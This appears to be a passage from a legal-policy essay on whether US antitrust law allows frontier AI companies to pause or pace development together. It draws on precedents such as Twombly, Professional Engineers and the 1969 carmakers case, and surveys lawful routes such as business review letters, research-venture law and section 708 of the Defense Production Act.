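The companies can rely on *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), another class action by ordinary customers. The customers claimed that the Baby Bells, the local telephone companies that came out of the AT&T breakup, had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. Among other evidence, they cited a newspaper interview in which one chief executive suggested that competing in a neighbour's territory would be wrong, even if it earned quick money. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company could have had its own reasons for staying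 in its territory. Since then, plaintiffs have had to include facts in their complaints that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible.

The subscribers have more evidence than the telephone customers did, because Amodei openly proposed coordination and Lehane described joint work already under way. Lehane's remark is probably their strongest evidence, since it points to private meetings whose records they could request if the case proceeds. But working together on safety falls short of agreeing to limit progress, and the work began before the essay that the subscribers call the offer.

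Anthropic's training delay adds a complication, because courts look for conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone, and giving up at least six weeks in a close race might qualify. Anthropic would reply that it had its own reason, since it has said for years that it would accept commercial losses for safety, and that it announced the delay without making it conditional on what anyone else did.

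Damages would be harder to win than a ruling that the companies had an agreement. The subscribers would have to show how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the pact and what that difference was worth to someone paying $20 a month. To get a court order, they would only have to show a threat of harm.

### Automatic illegality or a weighing of effects

Once a court finds an agreement, it has to choose a standard for judging it. Dividing up customers and limiting output are illegal *per se*, like price fixing, so the court condemns them without considering whether they had benefits. Most other agreements come under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show real harm to competition, and the defendants then have to show a benefit to competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the defendants could have achieved that benefit in a less restrictive way.

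Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is in form a promise by competitors not to develop or release products, which puts it close to a classic limit on output. If a court sees it that way, the companies lose without getting to explain the danger.

They would have two arguments for the more lenient test. First, judges hesitate to automatically condemn a kind of arrangement they have little experience with, and no American court has ruled on a pause in AI development. Second, the Supreme Court made an exception in 1984 for products that can't exist unless competitors agree on some limits, such as college football, where teams need common rules to have a game at all. The first argument seems stronger to me, since companies have been making AI models for years without a shared limit on how fast they develop them.

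### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

The rule of reason may not protect the companies either, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the country, so an industry could not escape the law by arguing that competition was bad for its customers or the public.

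The engineers' argument closely resembles the case for slowing AI, because in both, part of the danger falls on people who never bought anything. A client who chooses the cheapest engineer saves money, but the people who later cross the bridge bear some of the risk. Similarly, customers who want the newest AI model get it sooner, while everyone bears the risk of a disaster. Supporters of a slowdown may not welcome the comparison, since the Court refused to let an industry body address that problem by limiting competition.

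Some safety arguments remain open. The Court accepted that rules of professional conduct could be lawful if they made competition work better, and customers value products they can trust. A common test of how often models give dangerous advice would help a hospital choose between two of them, but a promise by both developers to release nothing for six months would not.

Felstead thinks there may be merit in the argument that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. A judge might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that only a failed safety test could trigger. But he also observes that a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any judge had accepted that argument. They would be weighing the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow the federal government's lead. This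 is the same restraint effect, but here it would discourage competitors from cooperating, whereas in the IBM and Microsoft cases it was supposed to discourage a monopolist from attacking rivals.

### The carmakers who slowed down pollution controls

The United States has already sued an industry for jointly slowing a technology. On 10 January 1969, a week before it sued IBM, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to avoid competing over equipment that reduces air pollution from cars.

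The arrangement appeared to serve the public, because smog was a growing problem in Los Angeles and the carmakers had set up a joint research programme and shared their patents for free. According to the government, they also agreed that none of them would announce or install a pollution device before the others were ready. They told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, which would have obliged the carmakers to buy them for the 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could fit their own devices to those models.

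The companies settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting anything. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and made them license the patents they had shared. Because the case never went to trial, it set no binding precedent. But it shows that the government was willing to treat an agreement about the timing of a technology as a restraint of trade, even without an agreement on prices.

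Supporters of a slowdown can fairly answer that the carmakers delayed safety equipment, while the AI companies want to delay a dangerous product. But the 1969 case also shows a risk of common safety standards. If developers agree on one set of tests and nobody gains by doing better, they can all end up doing no more than the tests require. A joint programme would be safer, legally and otherwise, if it left each company free to exceed the standard and advertise that it had done so.

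The carmakers' case also shows who can claim damages over a slowdown. Farmers whose crops were damaged by smog sued over the same conspiracy, and in 1973 an appeals court refused them damages because they were not part of the market the companies had restrained. Subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude are part of the market because they bought the product. A paying customer therefore has a better legal claim against a pact to slow AI than a bystander would have against a pact to neglect safety.

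### What rivals may ask the government for together

Competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would hurt other competitors. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, when it protected a publicity campaign by railways against the trucking industry, and extended the protection in 1965. It clearly covers the staff statement of July 2026, because the signatories made a single request to the US government. Much of Amodei's first essay is also a request to governments, and OpenAI's call for international standards seems equally protected.

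The protection covers the companies' request, but not the restrictions they place on each other while they wait for an answer. In the 1980s, a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor clients refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in and passed a law raising them, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal *per se*, even though the lawyers had wanted legislation and may have had a good cause. AI companies that slowed down together to press Congress for a law would risk the same result.

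The protection also does not extend to private rule-makers. In 1988 the Supreme Court denied it to a maker of steel electrical conduit. The company and others in the steel industry had packed a private association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a national safety code. An industry body that wrote standards for AI would face the same limit, even if governments later copied its rules.

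The plaintiffs in *Buist* seem to have tried to keep their claims outside this protection by conceding that the companies may ask for regulation. The companies will presumably argue that the whole exchange of 12 September was part of a public debate about what the government should do. Altman's statement that they need not wait for the government weakens that argument.

### Joint safety work, from low risk to high

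Most safety cooperation has little to do with speed, and Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most of it. The ratings below mostly follow his analysis, though the row on common standards involves more judgement.

| Joint work | Legal risk | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of vulnerabilities, attacks and accidents | Low | Passing on release dates, prices or customers' plans at the same time |
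| Testing each other's models, or writing common tests | Low | Making a pass a condition of release for everyone |
| Shared safety research, or pooled computing power for it | Low to moderate | Dividing up products or customers along the way |
| Common minimum safety standards | Moderate | Treating the minimum as a maximum, or using it to shut out small rivals |
| Separate contracts with one auditor who can trigger pauses | High | Letting one company's failed test stop another company's work |
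| A direct agreement on pauses or on speed | Highest | Binding commitments, checks and penalties |

Researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed the most detailed plan for a pause, and Felstead uses it to show how the antitrust risk depends on its details. An evaluator tests each new model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developer has fixed the problem and the model meets a safety threshold. If each company follows the plan only because the public expects it to, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk, but if the companies sign a contract with each other, they have agreed to limit output.

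In a third version, each company signs its own contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this more defensible, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. But one company's failure would still stop another's work, so a court could see the auditor as the centre of a single agreement. Amodei's embedded evaluators might raise a similar concern if one organization served several developers. The evaluators would need a strict rule against passing release plans from one developer to another.

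The terms that make a pact effective also make it legally riskier. As the last section explained, a pact holds only if its members can detect and punish cheating. But Felstead notes that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties are the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A vague promise to be careful is legally safe but may have no effect.

### The lawful routes

Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, companies describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department can reply that it doesn't currently intend to sue, reply that it will sue, or decline to say. In 2014 it gave a favourable answer to CyberPoint, a security company that wanted to let competitors share information about cyberattacks. The procedure would suit a plan to exchange warnings about AI models. But the department can change its mind, and a favourable answer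 doesn't stop customers or states from suing. Felstead suggested in 2025 that AI developers had not asked for a review because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off.

Congress has offered stronger protection to joint research since 1984. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to ventures that, under a contract, do research, run tests or exchange technical information. Companies that notify the government of the venture also face single rather than triple damages. If subscribers proved losses of $500 million, they would normally be owed $1.5 billion, and any one defendant could have to pay all of it. If the venture had given notice, they would be owed $500 million.

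The research law would cover joint tests of how easily users can trick a model. It would probably not cover a pause, because Congress excluded agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a member's products. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, end by a set date and are open to review.

A less familiar route is section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president consult companies and approve a voluntary agreement that helps the national defence, and companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General has to find that no less restrictive arrangement would work, and officials attend the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to let competing medical suppliers coordinate deliveries of protective equipment during the pandemic. Section 708 is the closest existing law to the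 waiver that Amodei asked for, and it can cover more than conversations, but it depends on the president wanting the agreement.

The agencies could also publish guidance. Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors described "safety zones", including one for joint research that faced at least three independent competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them, where several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. The old safety zone would not have settled much for a venture between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because lawyers could still dispute whether Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are close enough substitutes to count as competitors.

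Legislation is the cleanest answer. Congress could exempt some cooperation from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for cooperation on risks from frontier models, which would let the agencies go to court to stop any abuse of it. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 would protect AI companies that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Neither proposal clearly covers limits on the speed of AI development.

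Alternatively, Congress could order each developer to wait, test or stop. Obeying such a law is not a conspiracy, so the developers would not need an antitrust exemption. The waiting period in Amodei's second essay is a rule of this kind.

### Who wants a waiver and who doesn't

The companies and their critics don't always mean the same thing by "waiver." Amodei asked for a narrow one covering certain conversations. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A waiver for conversations would protect the companies while they discussed a limit on the pace of development, but not once they adopted one. An agency also couldn't grant a complete waiver by itself, because it can only promise not to sue.

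The administration's accusation of "moat-digging" comes from investors' slang, in which a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable business. In September, President Trump had rejected the companies' calls for regulation. A pact between Google and its two strongest challengers would also be hard to reconcile with Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson's view that the largest technology companies should not control those challengers.

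The charge is more convincing against some versions of the plan than others. If only the leaders slowed down, followers such as Meta and Moonshot would have a chance to catch up, so the pact would do little to protect the leaders' position. A law that imposed the same audits on every company could protect them more, because it would add to the fixed cost of entry. The added cost would be small for a company that spends billions of dollars on training, but it could matter to a start-up if the law covered companies that small.

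Critics on the left are just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Both write from an antimonopoly position, like their Open Markets colleague Sandeep Vaheesan, who criticized the Google remedies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but finds that his proposals all benefit Anthropic.

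Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The government puts those supervisors there and can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator whom Anthropic admits voluntarily, and who might want a much better-paid job there, is closer to the auditors who missed the fraud at Enron. This objection applies to voluntary pacts in general, but it is weaker against the law that Amodei now proposes if the government chooses the evaluators or can at least discipline them.

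Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption, for less political reasons. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them whether agreements to slow AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred business review letters to a statute because Congress tends to handle exemptions badly, but had little confidence in today's agencies either. Only one expert seemed open to an exemption, arguing that coordination without clear rules would be a slippery slope.

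One of the experts raised a deeper problem with leaving the matter to ordinary law. If agencies accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would be doing the balancing that the engineers' decision arguably forbids, and other industries would soon seek the same treatment for their own good causes. That expert still wanted guidance, because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But guidance that stayed within the engineers' decision could approve only shared testing and research, not a limit on the pace of AI development.

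Felstead wants a safe harbour, a defined set of activities that the companies could carry out without fear of a suit, and he too rejects a general exemption. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to say which safety cooperation the law already allows, so the complaint about uncertainty is older than the plan to slow down. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies have more room than the argument over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. That seems right for any cooperation short of an agreed limit on the pace of development. Lehane's account also suggests that legal uncertainty had not kept the three leaders from working together.

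There is less disagreement about a rule that binds each company separately. Amodei wants one, Karpf wants the government rather than the industry in charge, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation. One of the Chamber's experts opposed any exemption but called regulation in advance the best policy, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not protect the public on their own. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Antitrust law would not prevent such a rule, but Congress would have to pass it.
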